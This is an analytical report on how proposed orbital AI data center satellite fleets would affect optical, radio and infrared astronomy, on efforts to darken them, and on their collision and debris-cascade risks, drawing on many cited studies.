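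Much of the gap between the two studies comes from different assumptions about how much of an image a bright trail ruins. For satellites of magnitude 5, Hainaut counts the whole image as lost if a single trail crosses it. Jangid and colleagues discard a strip 100 arcseconds wide for a saturating trail. They discard every detector the trail crosses, out of 189 in the camera, only if the satellite is brighter than magnitude 2. They checked this rule against a few very bright trails in early Rubin images. If it holds, Hainaut's estimates of the losses at magnitudes 5 and 6 are probably too high.

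*The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026) uses 32 million measurements of satellite brightness from 2025 and concludes that a million satellites could leave trails in nearly all images a few degrees wide for several hours a night. Most of these images would still be partly usable. For comparison, the Rubin Observatory cites simulations in which 40,000 satellites leave a trail in about 10 percent of its images.

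Cutting the number of satellites by 90 percent reduces the average loss near sunset and sunrise by only about two-thirds, from 7 percent to 2.3 percent. The loss falls less than the number of satellites because trails overlap less in a smaller fleet, and one very bright satellite can still ruin much of an image.

### Where the limit of 100,000 comes from

Hainaut concludes that no more than about 100,000 satellites should orbit Earth, all of them too faint to see with the naked eye. Above that number, a telescope like the VLT would lose more to satellite trails than to equipment failures, which he says cause losses of up to 3 percent. The worst loss from a million satellites is 28 percent, so 100,000 would cause a loss of up to 2.8 percent. The loss would be smaller at most times and in most directions.

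The damage grows steadily with the number of satellites, so the threshold of 100,000 depends on how much loss astronomers are willing to accept. "This is not a hard number," Hainaut says in ESO's *Beyond the limit* (2026), adding that he would prefer 50,000.

The limit covers satellites of every kind. In July, ESO put the number of working satellites in orbit at just over 14,000, which leaves room for about 86,000 more, slightly fewer than Starcloud alone has proposed. Brighter satellites would lower the limit sharply. Hainaut estimates that Rubin would lose 3 percent of its image area to 2,000 satellites of magnitude 6, and 30 percent to 20,000, though these figures depend on the same assumption about ghost trails.

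### Light from data centers and light from mirrors

News reports about Hainaut's study often mention a night sky that is 200 to 300 percent brighter. That increase would come from the 50,000 mirrors that Reflect Orbital wants to launch by 2035, not from data centers.

| Fleet | Light scattered by the air, compared with a dark sky |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 data centers, magnitude 7 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 1,000,000 data centers, magnitude 5 | 0.7–0.9% |
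| 5,000 mirrors | 20–30% |
| 50,000 mirrors | 200–300% |

Satellites too faint for an instrument to record as trails also add a diffuse glow. SpaceX's million satellites would add 0.6 to 1.5 percent to the brightness of a dark sky at magnitude 7, and 4 to 10 percent at magnitude 5. Artificial light adds less than 1 percent at the best observatory sites. The glow matters mainly for spectrographs, which split light into its colors, and for cameras that photograph the whole sky. A large telescope's camera would instead record each of these satellites as a trail.

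The mirrors would harm the VLT mainly by brightening the sky. Trails from all 50,000 would spoil less than 1 percent of an image, but the site would be only about as dark as the edge of a suburb. At Rubin, where Hainaut assumes that one such trail ruins a whole image, the trails would ruin between 30 and 100 percent of the images taken while the mirrors were sunlit.

Hainaut assumes mirrors of about 3,000 square meters, each casting a beam at least 5 km wide. From outside the beam, each mirror would look about as bright as Venus.

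The estimated brightness outside the beam depends on a guess about how good the mirrors are. In Hainaut's model, only a tenth of the sunlight goes into the beam, and the rest scatters in all directions below the mirror. If nine tenths went into the beam instead, the scattered light would be one ninth as bright, and 50,000 mirrors would brighten the sky by roughly 20 to 40 percent. That would still exceed the 10 percent maximum that the International Astronomical Union recommends.

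A Reflect Orbital spokesperson said every spot of light would be "requested, approved and contained" (Pultarova, 2026, *The growing number of satellites in orbit could soon make telescopes obsolete*). This would keep the beams away from observatories but wouldn't remove the scattered light. In July, the FCC approved one test mirror, 18 meters on a side (Zhang, 2026, *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers*).

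### Why Rubin's chief scientist expects worse

At a National Academies meeting on 4 June, Tony Tyson, Rubin's chief scientist, gave far higher estimates for data centers. *Interference with optical astronomy by new bright satellites* (Tyson, 2026) puts each satellite at magnitude 0 when it is at least 30 degrees above the horizon, with glints as bright as Venus. Tyson expects a million satellites to make the sky about as bright as a half-moon does, which would rule out most of Rubin's planned science.

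*Astronomers fear orbital data centers will interfere with observations* (Foust, SpaceNews, 2026) reported Tyson's warnings. The article gives magnitude 0 as the average for the glints, but Tyson's slides give that figure for the whole satellite.

Most of the difference from Hainaut's result comes from the assumed brightness of the satellites. A satellite of magnitude 0 is about 630 times as bright as one of magnitude 7. Multiplying Hainaut's scattered light by 630 would make a dark sky 70 to 95 percent brighter. A half-moon, which gives about a tenth of a full Moon's light, makes a dark sky roughly three to five times as bright. So the two astronomers' results for the glow would be fairly close if they assumed equally bright satellites.

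Tyson's magnitude is close to what the sphere model in *Rings in the Sky* gives for a satellite that SpaceX has done nothing to darken. Hainaut told Pultarova that the data centers would be about as visible as Starlink, because SpaceX has tilted the reflective surfaces away from Earth and points the satellite's narrow end downward. The estimate from Jangid's team falls between the two, with typical magnitudes around 6 and much brighter glints, but it is for a satellite with 400 kilowatts of solar panels, and SpaceX has since described one with a peak of 150 kilowatts. Nobody can check these estimates against measurements until a satellite flies.

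Tyson also counts satellites that have not yet reached their final orbits. SpaceX would park new satellites in a low orbit for checks before raising them. If launches continued at a steady rate, the parked satellites would form permanent "bright lanes" that Rubin could not avoid. Hainaut's simulation leaves them out. Bassa and colleagues also left such satellites out of their earlier study because there would be 10 to 100 times fewer of them than working satellites, and they would mainly affect the start and end of the night.

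The lanes of climbing satellites are plausible, but Tyson seems to overstate their brightness. His slides describe 130,000 satellites launched a year, with panels that together outshine the full Moon. If each satellite climbs for about 16 days, as SpaceX expects, fewer than 6,000 would be climbing at once. Matching the full Moon would take about 120,000 satellites of magnitude 0.

The Rubin simulations show the sky brightening more than tenfold near twilight, but they assume brighter satellites than Hainaut does and include light that a telescope would record as trails. Their figure is therefore an upper estimate of the glow between trails and is not directly comparable with Hainaut's scattered-light figure.

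### Telescopes in orbit

Moving telescopes into space does not necessarily solve the problem, since many of them orbit at similar heights to the satellites. Alejandro Borlaff, Pamela Marcum and Steve Howell of NASA simulated four such telescopes in a study that Nature published in December 2025. They assumed 560,000 satellites by the end of the 2030s. Nature Asia gives the results:

| Telescope | Images with at least one trail | Average satellites per exposure |
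|---|---|---|
| Hubble | 39.6% | 2.14 |
| SPHEREx (NASA, infrared) | about 96% | 5.64 |
| ARRAKIHS (Europe, planned for 2030) | about 96% | 69 |
| Xuntian (China, planned) | about 96% | 92 |

Satellites would affect 39.6 percent of Hubble's images, which is closer to two in five than the one in three that Scientific American gives. The affected images would contain more than five satellites on average. Hubble would be relatively lightly affected because it photographs a tiny area of sky. More than 4 percent of its recent images already contain a satellite track, according to *Planned satellite constellations may swamp future orbiting telescopes*.

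An image with a trail can still be useful, so these percentages are not the share of data lost. But where a trail crosses, "the pixels themselves are lost", Borlaff says in Physics Today's *As satellite population surges, so does the impact on astronomy*.

The NASA team finished its study before SpaceX applied to launch a million data centers. If SpaceX built them all, the number of satellites would nearly triple, so the published losses could be too low. The James Webb Space Telescope would be unaffected because it is about 1.5 million km from Earth, but a telescope that far away is expensive to launch and hard to repair.

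### Radio and infrared interference

Satellites' electronics emit radio waves day and night, even in Earth's shadow, so radio telescopes would not get the break that optical telescopes get in the middle of the night, when satellites go dark. If a million satellites were spread evenly around Earth at an altitude of 1,000 km, about 68,000 of them, or 7 percent, would be above a telescope's horizon at any time.

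*Forecasting the occupancy of satellite megaconstellations in SKA observations* (2026) describes three kinds of interference: signals that satellites transmit deliberately, radiation that leaks from their electronics, and signals from the ground that bounce off them. *Towards Genuine Coexistence* (2026), a study of possible radio limits, predicts that leaked radiation would matter most for data centers, which would communicate mainly by laser. Each satellite's computers would use about 120 kilowatts, and nobody has measured how much radio noise that would produce in orbit.

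Starlink shows that leaks can be a problem. *The Growing Impact of Unintended Starlink Broadband Emission on Radio Astronomy* (2025) analyzed about 76 million images of the whole sky, taken over 29 days at the Australian site of SKA-Low, part of the Square Kilometre Array radio telescope now under construction. International rules protect only 3.7 percent of the frequencies SKA-Low will use, and astronomers have detected leaks from satellites even in some of the protected frequencies. At higher frequencies, from 1 to 26 gigahertz, *SNIFFLES I* (2026) finds that satellites already affect observations "to a significant degree".

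The search for faint radio waves from hydrogen in the early universe is among the research most at risk. *An Attempt to Search for Unintended Electromagnetic Radiation from Starlink Satellites* (2026) calls unintended radiation from satellites an increasingly serious challenge for this search. Data centers could also affect astronomy at millimeter wavelengths indirectly, because Starlink would need more radio capacity to carry their data to and from the ground.

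Infrared telescopes would detect the satellites' heat. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts this at about 100 kilowatts per satellite and calls it "a major headache for infrared astronomy". A 100-square-meter radiator at 27 °C, facing a telescope 500 km away, would be about 3,000 times as bright as the star Vega at a wavelength of 10 micrometers. Making the radiator darker in visible light would not reduce its infrared glow, which would continue in Earth's shadow.

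It is unclear how much data infrared telescopes would lose. Neither Hainaut nor Jangid's team modeled it. Ground-based instruments at these wavelengths already observe through warm, glowing air and often take many very short exposures, so they may be able to discard the ones that contain a satellite.

### The science most at risk

The search for near-Earth asteroids is especially vulnerable. Asteroids inside Earth's orbit never appear far from the Sun in the sky, so astronomers have to look for them soon after sunset or shortly before sunrise, when sunlit satellites are most numerous.

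Rubin typically needs six separate observations to discover an object in the Solar System. If satellites spoil 7 percent of the pixels in each twilight image, the chance that all six observations of an asteroid escape is

0.93⁶ ≈ 65 percent

About a third of asteroids would therefore lose at least one observation. Rubin could still find some of them with later observations, but it would have few extra chances to find an asteroid that is visible for only a few nights.

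A brighter sky would also hide the smallest asteroids. The minimum brightness a telescope can detect rises with the square root of the sky's brightness. The upper estimate from the Rubin simulations is a twilight sky 11 times as bright. An asteroid would then have to be about 3.3 times as bright to be detected, which means 1.8 times as wide at the same distance. With Hainaut's figures for satellites of magnitude 7, the effect would be negligible.

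Brief events are also at risk because astronomers may get only one chance to see them. A flare on a star can last about an hour, so a satellite trail in the wrong place could hide it permanently. Losing one image of a supernova matters much less, since some stay visible for around 100 days. A short flash from a satellite can also cause a false alarm because it can look like a real event.

Surveys that measure enormous numbers of faint galaxies can tolerate losing some of them, but faint trails that software fails to remove can slightly distort the measurements of the rest. According to Tyson, Rubin will collect so much data that these errors will limit its results more than a shortage of galaxies will.

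Spectrographs are generally less affected than cameras because they spread light into its colors, which makes many satellites too faint to detect. At low and medium resolution, light from brighter satellites can be about as strong as the signal from the target, and an astronomer may not notice it. Bassa and colleagues found that high-resolution spectrographs, used for work such as measuring the motion of stars, are almost immune. Cameras with small fields of view and short exposures would also lose little, as would observations around midnight in winter.

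## Whether the satellites can be made dark enough

SpaceX's record with Starlink is the best reason to think these losses could be much smaller. The V2 Mini, a recent Starlink model, is more than four times as large as the first satellites but looks about a third as bright at the same height. Barentine said in *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy* that the result "wasn't ideal for astronomy" but was far better than astronomers had feared in 2019. He worries that the data centers would undo that progress.

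### Starlink's record

SpaceX launched its first 60 Starlink satellites in May 2019, and they were unexpectedly bright. In January 2020 it launched DarkSat, which had a less reflective coating, and in June VisorSat, which had a fold-out sunshade (Peterson, 2020, *Astronomers seek to reduce glare from satellite swarms*). SpaceX chose the sunshade, and from August it launched full batches of VisorSats.

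The shade cut the average brightness by a factor of 3.6. But it also interfered with the lasers that link satellites to each other, so SpaceX left it off the next model, V1.5 (Mallama 2026, *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites*). V1.5 was about twice as bright as VisorSat. Data center satellites will also depend on lasers, which probably rules out a similar shade.

*Simulated impact on LSST data of Starlink V1.5 and V2 satellites* (Kandula, 2025) reports that SpaceX gave its V2 satellites mirror film, black paint and solar panels that can turn partly away from the Sun. The film reflects sunlight in a single direction, away from the ground, instead of scattering it. An early version scattered one part in 100,000 of the light it reflected, and Hainaut reports that SpaceX had cut this to one part in ten million by 2022.

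Mallama and Cole (2025), in *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU*, give average magnitudes for each model:

| Satellite | Height | Average magnitude | Average adjusted to a distance of 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink V1.0 | 550 km | 5.05 | 5.89 |
| Starlink VisorSat | 550 km | 6.43 | 7.21 |
| Starlink V1.5 | 550 km | 5.67 | 6.34 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 550 km | 6.36 | 7.22 |
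| Starlink V2 Mini | 485 km | 6.24 | 7.15 |
| Starlink V2 Mini, direct-to-cell | 350 km | 5.16 | 6.47 |
| OneWeb | 1,200 km | 7.85 | 7.05 |

At equal distance, SpaceX's V2 Mini satellite is 1.33 magnitudes fainter than the V1.0, a factor of 3.4. The V2 Mini is also at least four times as large, so SpaceX has cut the light from each square meter by a factor of about 14.

Starlink's direct-to-cell satellites, which connect to ordinary phones, look almost as bright as the first Starlinks, partly because they fly so low. VisorSats brightened by about 0.6 magnitudes between 2021 and 2026. Mallama contacted SpaceX but could not find out why. If data center satellites brightened as much over a five-year life, they would end it about 1.7 times as bright as they began.

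### The limit astronomers ask for

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends that a satellite at or below 550 km be fainter than magnitude 7. For a satellite at a greater height h, in kilometers, its magnitude V should satisfy

V > 7 + 2.5 log₁₀(h/550)

The brightness limit gets stricter with height because higher satellites cross the sky more slowly. A satellite twice as high spends about twice as long on each pixel of a telescope's camera, so it has to be half as bright to leave an equally strong trail. At 1,002 km, Starmind's maximum altitude, the limit is magnitude 7.65. A satellite there that met SpaceX's stated goal of magnitude 7 would be 1.8 times as bright as the limit allows.

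The magnitude 7 limit keeps satellites invisible to the naked eye and also protects cameras. The American Astronomical Society warns that, at the Rubin Observatory, ghost images from one bright trail can spoil an area more than ten times as large as the trail.

Most current satellites exceed the IAU brightness limit. *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits* (Rayworth, Vida and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of 5,118 satellites over 36 nights in Ontario in late 2024. Starlink satellites exceeded the limit on about a quarter of the passes that the cameras could have seen, OneWeb satellites on about 6 percent, and satellites in Guowang, a Chinese constellation, on more than half.

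The figure for Starlink is probably too low, because the cameras reliably detected satellites only down to magnitude 6.15 and could have missed many between 6.15 and 7. In Mallama and Cole's data, magnitude 7 is one standard deviation fainter than the average for a V2 Mini at 485 km, which suggests that about five in six observations are brighter than the limit.

Rayworth and colleagues see OneWeb as proof that operators can make satellites dark enough with current technology. But at equal distance, OneWeb satellites are slightly brighter than V2 Minis. They look fainter from the ground mainly because they orbit more than twice as high.

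### Why data centers are harder to darken

The solar arrays on SpaceX's AI1 satellite will produce up to 150 kilowatts, at 250 watts per square meter, according to BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*. That implies 600 square meters of panels, nearly six times the area on a recent Starlink satellite. The whole satellite covers about 800 square meters.

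Suppose a data center satellite has ten times the area of a V2 Mini and reflects sunlight equally well. It would be brighter by

2.5 log₁₀(10) = 2.5 magnitudes

At a distance of 1,000 km, its average magnitude would be about 4.7 instead of 7.2, easily visible under a dark sky.

| Goal for a satellite overhead at 1,000 km | Magnitude | Further cut in brightness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Too faint for most people to see under a fairly dark sky | 6 | 3 times |
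| SpaceX's goal | 7 | 8 times |
| IAU limit | 7.65 | 15 times |

Protecting stargazers is therefore much easier than protecting telescopes. To meet the IAU limit, SpaceX would have to dim its satellites again by as much as it did between V1.0 and the V2 Mini.

One very large satellite is already fainter than this scaling rule predicts. AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird 6 has 3.5 times the area of the company's previous model, so astronomers expected it to be 1.4 magnitudes brighter. Mallama and Cole (2026), in *BlueBird 6 is Fainter than Block 1 Satellites*, found it was 0.55 magnitudes fainter, probably because small structures on its underside intercept sunlight. Per square meter, it looked almost six times darker. It still averaged magnitude 3.85, 18 times brighter than the IAU limit.

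Starlink's methods may not work well for space data centers. Mirror film works on the satellite's body, but Elon Musk, quoted by Foust, describes AI1 as mostly solar panels and radiator, with everything else "pretty small by comparison". Turning the panels away from the Sun also reduces their power, which is what a data center's owner sells. A 20-degree turn cuts power by 6 percent, and a 45-degree turn cuts it by 29 percent.

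Dawn-dusk orbits help because the panels' dark backs face people on the night side. But satellites in SpaceX's tilted orbits pass over the night side, and people closer to the sunset line than the satellites are can see the panels' sunlit faces.

If a black radiator at 27 °C faced the Sun, it would absorb about 1,300 watts per square meter and shed only about 920, so it could not cool the satellite. The company can paint the radiator white, which makes it bright, or keep it edge-on to the Sun, which keeps it cool and dark.

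Keeping a radiator edge-on to the Sun takes precise control. If a white radiator of 100 square meters tipped 5 degrees toward the Sun, it would be about magnitude 3 to someone 1,000 km away who saw its sunlit face at 60 degrees from head-on. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* assumes that radiators flex by 5 degrees in normal use.

Even so, that study's results give SpaceX some reason for optimism. If most of the light comes from the panels, scaling the study's 400-kilowatt satellite down to AI1's 150 kilowatts would dim it from a typical magnitude of 6 to about 7. Glints from the panels would still reach magnitude 3 to 5.

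### What darker designs give up

Raising a satellite from 550 to 1,000 km makes it 1.3 magnitudes fainter overhead. The IAU limit tightens by only half as much, so the satellite comes closer to meeting it. But higher satellites are visible for longer. Rayworth and colleagues calculate that satellites at 1,200 km are visible for seven to ten hours a night, compared with a little over three at 550 km. The IAU recommends staying below 600 km, but most of Starmind's orbits would be higher.

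Mirror film on a satellite's underside can reflect sunlight away from the ground. Sunlight that reaches a satellite over the night side has just passed the edge of the Earth. If it hits a flat, level mirror, it leaves at the same angle and passes the opposite edge by the same margin. The reflected beam crosses low Earth orbit, where Hubble and other space telescopes could pass through it. The resulting flash would be brief because the beam is only about half a degree wide.

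A larger satellite leaves a wider trail. *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy* (2025), written for the Rubin Observatory, gives a formula by which a 70-meter satellite at 1,000 km could leave a trail more than 14 arcseconds wide, compared with about 2 for a very small one. A wider trail spreads the light over more pixels, making it less likely to saturate the camera, but astronomers have to discard a wider strip of the image.

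Any darkening method that relies on a satellite's orientation fails if the operator loses control of the satellite. About 1 percent of Starlink satellites have failed in orbit, according to *Rings in the Sky*. At that rate, 10,000 satellites in a fleet of a million would fail. A tumbling satellite with hundreds of square meters of panels could flash repeatedly. Its paint and film would still work, but they might not face the right way.

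It is also unclear how firm SpaceX's goal is. *Rings in the Sky*, by Boley, Lawler and Rein, reports that some operators who once aimed for magnitude 7 have since called it unrealistic, and cites SpaceX's April 2020 statement about Starlink as its example. SpaceX offers its darkening materials to other companies, which would help if Starcloud or Blue Origin used them.

### Scheduling around the satellites

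Astronomers can point telescopes where there are fewer sunlit satellites, or close the shutter as one passes. Closing the shutter could work for the VLT's narrow-field camera. In Hainaut's simulation, an early-evening exposure has an average of 4.3 trails. Closing the shutter for two seconds each time would lose about 9 seconds, or 3 percent of the exposure, and save the 6 percent of the image that the trails would spoil. The telescope would need accurate predictions of every satellite's position.

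The Rubin Observatory could not avoid satellites this way. Its camera covers 9.6 square degrees, so in the same simulation five or six sunlit satellites would be in view at any moment, and the shutter would almost never open at that hour. Jangid and colleagues consider dodging individual satellites practical for at most a few thousand bright ones.

They see more promise in pointing Rubin east in the evening and west before dawn, away from the sunlit satellites. That would protect many observations of distant galaxies, which astronomers can make at other times. It would not help the search for asteroids inside Earth's orbit, because astronomers have to look toward the Sun to find them. This approach works better if companies keep their satellites in tight rings.

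SpaceX could also turn the satellites' panels to keep glints away from Rubin. This would remove some of the worst trails but not the steady light from the rest of each satellite, and it might send the glints to another observatory.

### Removing trails with software

Rubin's software already finds trails and discards the affected pixels, both when it combines images and when it compares them to look for changes. This works well for objects that stay in place, such as galaxies. If trails spoil 7 percent of the pixels in each twilight image, a combined image loses about 7 percent of its exposure time at any point. Sensitivity depends on the square root of exposure time, so it falls by less than 4 percent.

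NASA makes a similar argument about its space telescopes. A spokesperson told Scientific American that standard processing removes most of the trails in Hubble's images, and that SPHEREx looks at its targets repeatedly.

But software cannot recover a brief event that a satellite trail has hidden, or remove the extra noise from a brighter sky. It also doesn't help people who look at the sky without a telescope.

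### Moving astronomy to space

Space telescopes avoid the satellite light that air scatters, but satellites still leave trails in images taken from low orbit. Borlaff and colleagues, the NASA team that simulated these trails, propose keeping satellite fleets below the orbits of space telescopes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *More than 500000 satellites are set to orbit Earth by 2040*. Starmind would not fit that plan because its satellites would orbit as high as 1,002 km, well above Hubble at about 500 km.

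The team behind Europe's ARRAKIHS telescope disputes how bad the damage would be. The telescope will spend most of its time pointed away from Earth, and the team found in its analysis that trails would cover less of each image than Borlaff's study suggests.

Telescopes far from Earth, such as James Webb, avoid the satellite trails but cannot replace the large telescopes on the ground. Webb cost about $10 billion and has a mirror 6.5 meters across. The Extremely Large Telescope, which ESO is building in Chile for about $2 billion, will have a mirror 39 meters across, with roughly 36 times the area. Moving professional astronomy to space would also leave the sky just as crowded for amateur astronomers and everyone else.

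### What the first satellites will show

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in June that the first full AI1 satellites would probably launch in late 2027, Foust reports. The company plans to test computers on Starlink satellites before then, but these won't have AI1's large panels, so the tests will provide little evidence of how bright AI1 will be.

Observing a single AI1 in its final orbit could settle much of the argument. For an 800-square-meter satellite overhead at 1,000 km, the sphere model in *Rings in the Sky* gives magnitude 0.8, scaling up from a V2 Mini gives about 5, and SpaceX is aiming for 7. These differences are large enough for observers with binoculars to detect. Mallama and Cole established BlueBird 6's average brightness from only 258 observations, most of them made by eye.

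Observers would need to measure satellites in both the dawn-dusk and the tilted orbits, because people on the ground would see different sides of them in each. They would also need to measure how much the brightness varies. If AI1's brightness varies as much as the V2 Mini's, its average has to be about one magnitude fainter than the IAU limit for 95 percent of sightings to meet that limit. Early measurements would also show how bright the satellites are as they climb, but it would take years to learn how they age and how many fail.

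If the first satellites turn out to be about magnitude 5 overhead, a full Starmind could still put several visible satellites in a dark winter evening sky for every visible star.

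## Collisions, debris and pollution from launches and re-entries

Making satellites darker does not prevent them from colliding. Novelly reports that the ICEF roadmap also warns of a growing "risk of collisions" among thousands of data centers moving at 17,000 miles per hour (7.6 km per second). At that speed, a collision between two satellites can produce thousands of fragments, any of which can hit something else.

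### Why encounters multiply

Ten satellites make up 45 pairs that could collide, and a hundred make up 4,950. Putting ten times as many satellites in the same space therefore creates about a hundred times as many chances for two of them to meet. For satellites moving at random through a shell, meaning a band of altitude around Earth, the number of encounters per second is

N²Au/(2V)

where N is the number of satellites, V the volume of the shell, u the typical speed at which two satellites approach each other, and A the area of the target that each presents to the other.

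Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, applied this formula to the most crowded Starlink shell as of June 2025. This shell is about 30 km thick, centered on an altitude of 550 km, and their density figure implies that it holds around 3,600 satellites. They counted any pass within 10 meters as a possible collision, because a Starlink satellite is about 30 meters long and could be pointing in any direction. If nobody steered the satellites, there would be a possible collision every 11 days. The other rows of the table scale up that result.

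| Satellites in the shell | Possible collisions anywhere in the shell | Possible collisions for one satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | One every 11 days | One every 54 years |
| 36,000 | One every 2.6 hours | One every 5 years |
| 360,000 | One every 1.6 minutes | One every 6 months |

When traffic in an orbital shell rises tenfold, the owner of a single satellite faces ten times the collision risk, but the total number of collisions rises a hundredfold, and everyone who uses the shell is exposed to the debris.

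A larger fleet increases each satellite's risk of colliding with other satellites and with debris that the fleet itself produces. Forethought argues that the risk to each satellite does not grow with the size of the fleet, but this is true only of natural dust and of debris already in orbit.

Crowding also depends on where the satellites are. The OECD's *Managing vulnerabilities dependencies and sustainability risks of the space economy* notes that active satellites cluster between 400 and 600 km. Starmind would occupy a taller range, up to 1,002 km, which lowers its density.

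The formula ignores that SpaceX can also arrange its own satellites to miss each other. But the arrangement would have to be very precise. In the densest dawn-dusk planes, satellites would follow one another 8 km apart, or about one second of flight. Two satellites that met where the dawn-dusk rings cross above the equator would collide almost head-on, at about 14.5 km per second. SpaceX could avoid this by keeping the rings at different heights or timing the crossings.

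### How satellites avoid collisions

Radars and telescopes track large objects, and computers predict where each will be over the next few days. If two are likely to pass too close, one of them fires its thruster to shift its orbit slightly. Starlink satellites do this without human involvement and move by default, according to *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026). SpaceX has also built Stargaze, a satellite-based tracking system that screens other operators' orbits for free.

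Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance maneuvers from June to November 2025, according to an FCC filing that *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026) cites. That is about 810 a day. Forethought puts the annual rate at 35 to 40 maneuvers per satellite. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one maneuver every second. The rate would probably rise, because each satellite would have more neighbors.

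Forethought reports no confirmed Starlink failures from debris strikes in about 27,000 satellite-years (one satellite-year is one satellite operating for one year). A fleet of a million satellites would accumulate that many satellite-years every ten days. Starlink's record is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one failure per 9,000 satellite-years, which would mean about 110 failures a year in a fleet of a million. Starmind's satellites would also be much larger targets, and many would fly where there is more debris.

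### Losing control

Satellites can avoid collisions only while their operators can command them and know where everything is. Thiele and colleagues propose a measure called the CRASH Clock, which estimates how soon a possible collision would occur anywhere in low Earth orbit if all maneuvers stopped.

In January 2018, before the large constellations, an operator that lost contact with its satellites had an estimated 164 days to fix the problem before a collision. By June 2025, the estimate had fallen to 5.5 days. It depends on a 10-meter rule that counts some near misses as collisions.

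By the same method, a million satellites spread between 550 and 1,002 km would have a possible collision about every three minutes. SpaceX's satellites would also be 70 to 75 meters long, more than twice the length of current Starlinks, which could cut the interval to 40 seconds. These figures are rough because the satellites would start in formation and take time to drift into random positions. Still, SpaceX would need to recover from a fleet-wide failure within days, and perhaps hours.

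A solar storm could cause such a failure. The storm heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows the satellites, moving them away from their predicted positions. It can also disrupt their electronics. Forethought reports that a moderate storm in February 2022 brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, which were at an altitude of only 210 km. Satellites at their normal altitude survived.

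A storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859 would be a much harder test. Forethought expects one every 150 to 500 years, or a 2 to 6 percent chance in any decade. Forethought suggests that operators could reduce drag by turning satellites edge-on to their direction of travel. Data centers in dawn-dusk orbits would already fly that way, because panels that face the Sun there are edge-on. Those in SpaceX's tilted orbits would have to turn, and might lose power.

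### Debris too small to track

Ground-based tracking generally picks up objects of 10 cm or more. *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* gives estimates from the European Space Agency for February 2026:

| Size | Objects in orbit |
|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | 68,450 |
| 1 to 10 cm | 1.5 million |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 230 million |

A satellite can't avoid a fragment that nobody has tracked. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* estimates that Sun-synchronous satellites would meet debris from equatorial orbits at about 10 km per second, because their paths cross nearly at right angles. At that speed, a 10-gram fragment has about 500,000 joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 120 grams of TNT.

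A fragment that size could put a hole in a solar panel or destroy a computer, but it would not shatter a three-ton satellite. Debris researchers commonly assume that a satellite breaks up completely when a collision delivers more than 40 joules per gram of its mass. For SpaceX's design, that would take an object of two to four kilograms. Most objects of that mass are large enough to track, so the main danger from smaller debris is that it could disable satellites and leave them unable to avoid the larger pieces.

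### The collision cascade

In the 1970s, NASA scientists proposed that an orbit could become so crowded that one collision would cause a growing chain of others. *Space Sustainability* (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais. Many people call such a chain Kessler syndrome.

The process works like an epidemic. A fragment stays in orbit until air drag brings it down or it hits a satellite. If it breaks up the satellite, it creates more fragments that can do the same. When each fragment creates, on average, more than one of these before it falls, the number of fragments keeps growing even if nobody launches anything new.

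Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, calculates how large a fleet can be before this happens. The starting point is an older formula for objects that can't steer. In simplified symbols, the critical number is

4πr³vρC(A/m)/(1.1Fuσ)

where r is the radius of the orbit, v the orbital speed, ρ the density of the air, C the drag coefficient and A/m a fragment's area divided by its mass. The quantities on the top describe how fast drag removes fragments. On the bottom, F is the number of dangerous fragments from each breakup, which Lewis takes as 112, u is the impact speed and σ the size of the target. The critical number is proportional to air density, and the air at 1,000 km is about a hundred times thinner than at 550 km. All else being equal, the higher orbit can hold only about a hundredth as many satellites.

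Lewis then adjusts the formula to reflect how modern operators run their satellites. Lewis assumes that the satellites avoid 99 percent of the collisions they would otherwise have, last five years and then steer themselves out of orbit, but that 1 percent fail. Each fleet is modeled alone, with no other satellites or debris in orbit.

Debris from a fleet above the "runaway" threshold would grow without limit over an infinite time. Debris from a fleet above the lower, "unstable" threshold would grow until it reached a steady level. Of 16 fleets, Lewis finds six that may exceed the runaway threshold and three more that exceed the unstable one. The six include all four US data center fleets in the study.

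| Fleet | Result |
|---|---|
| Starmind | Above the runaway threshold, with satellites the size of either Starlink's or SpaceX's new design |
| Starcloud | Above it if the satellites are as large as Starlink's; just above it at twice the size of Starcloud-1 |
| Project Sunrise | Above it with only 300 satellites at 1,800 km, where the threshold is less than one |
| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | Above it with Starlink-sized satellites (20,000 planned, threshold 16,824 at 700 km); below it with smaller ones |

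Starcloud and Cowboy Space have since reported far larger sizes to the FCC than any Lewis used for them, which makes both results look worse.

Lewis's model is optimistic because it leaves out existing debris and the other fleets, and assumes that collision avoidance never breaks down. Its satellite failure rate may be too pessimistic, though, because most failed Starlink satellites can still steer or come down. A cascade would also be slower than the word "runaway" suggests. Thiele and colleagues say its first phase is slow growth over decades to centuries, and that some researchers think it has already begun.

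In an earlier study, Lewis and Kessler found that by March 2025 the number of objects at altitudes between 520 and 1,000 km exceeded the critical number. That is almost exactly the range the FCC has authorized for Starmind. They assumed that no satellite could steer, which Lewis now considers overly pessimistic.

### When avoidance can't keep up

Lewis assumes that satellites avoid collisions equally well however much debris there is. Gopalan and Honnappa think this is unrealistic, because more fragments mean more close approaches to screen and more maneuvers to plan. In their model, the chance that a satellite fails to avoid a threatening fragment is

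a + (1 − a)q/(q + Q)

where a is the failure rate in a clean orbit, q the number of fragments and Q the system's capacity to handle them. If a is 5 percent, the failure rate rises to about 52 percent once q equals Q.

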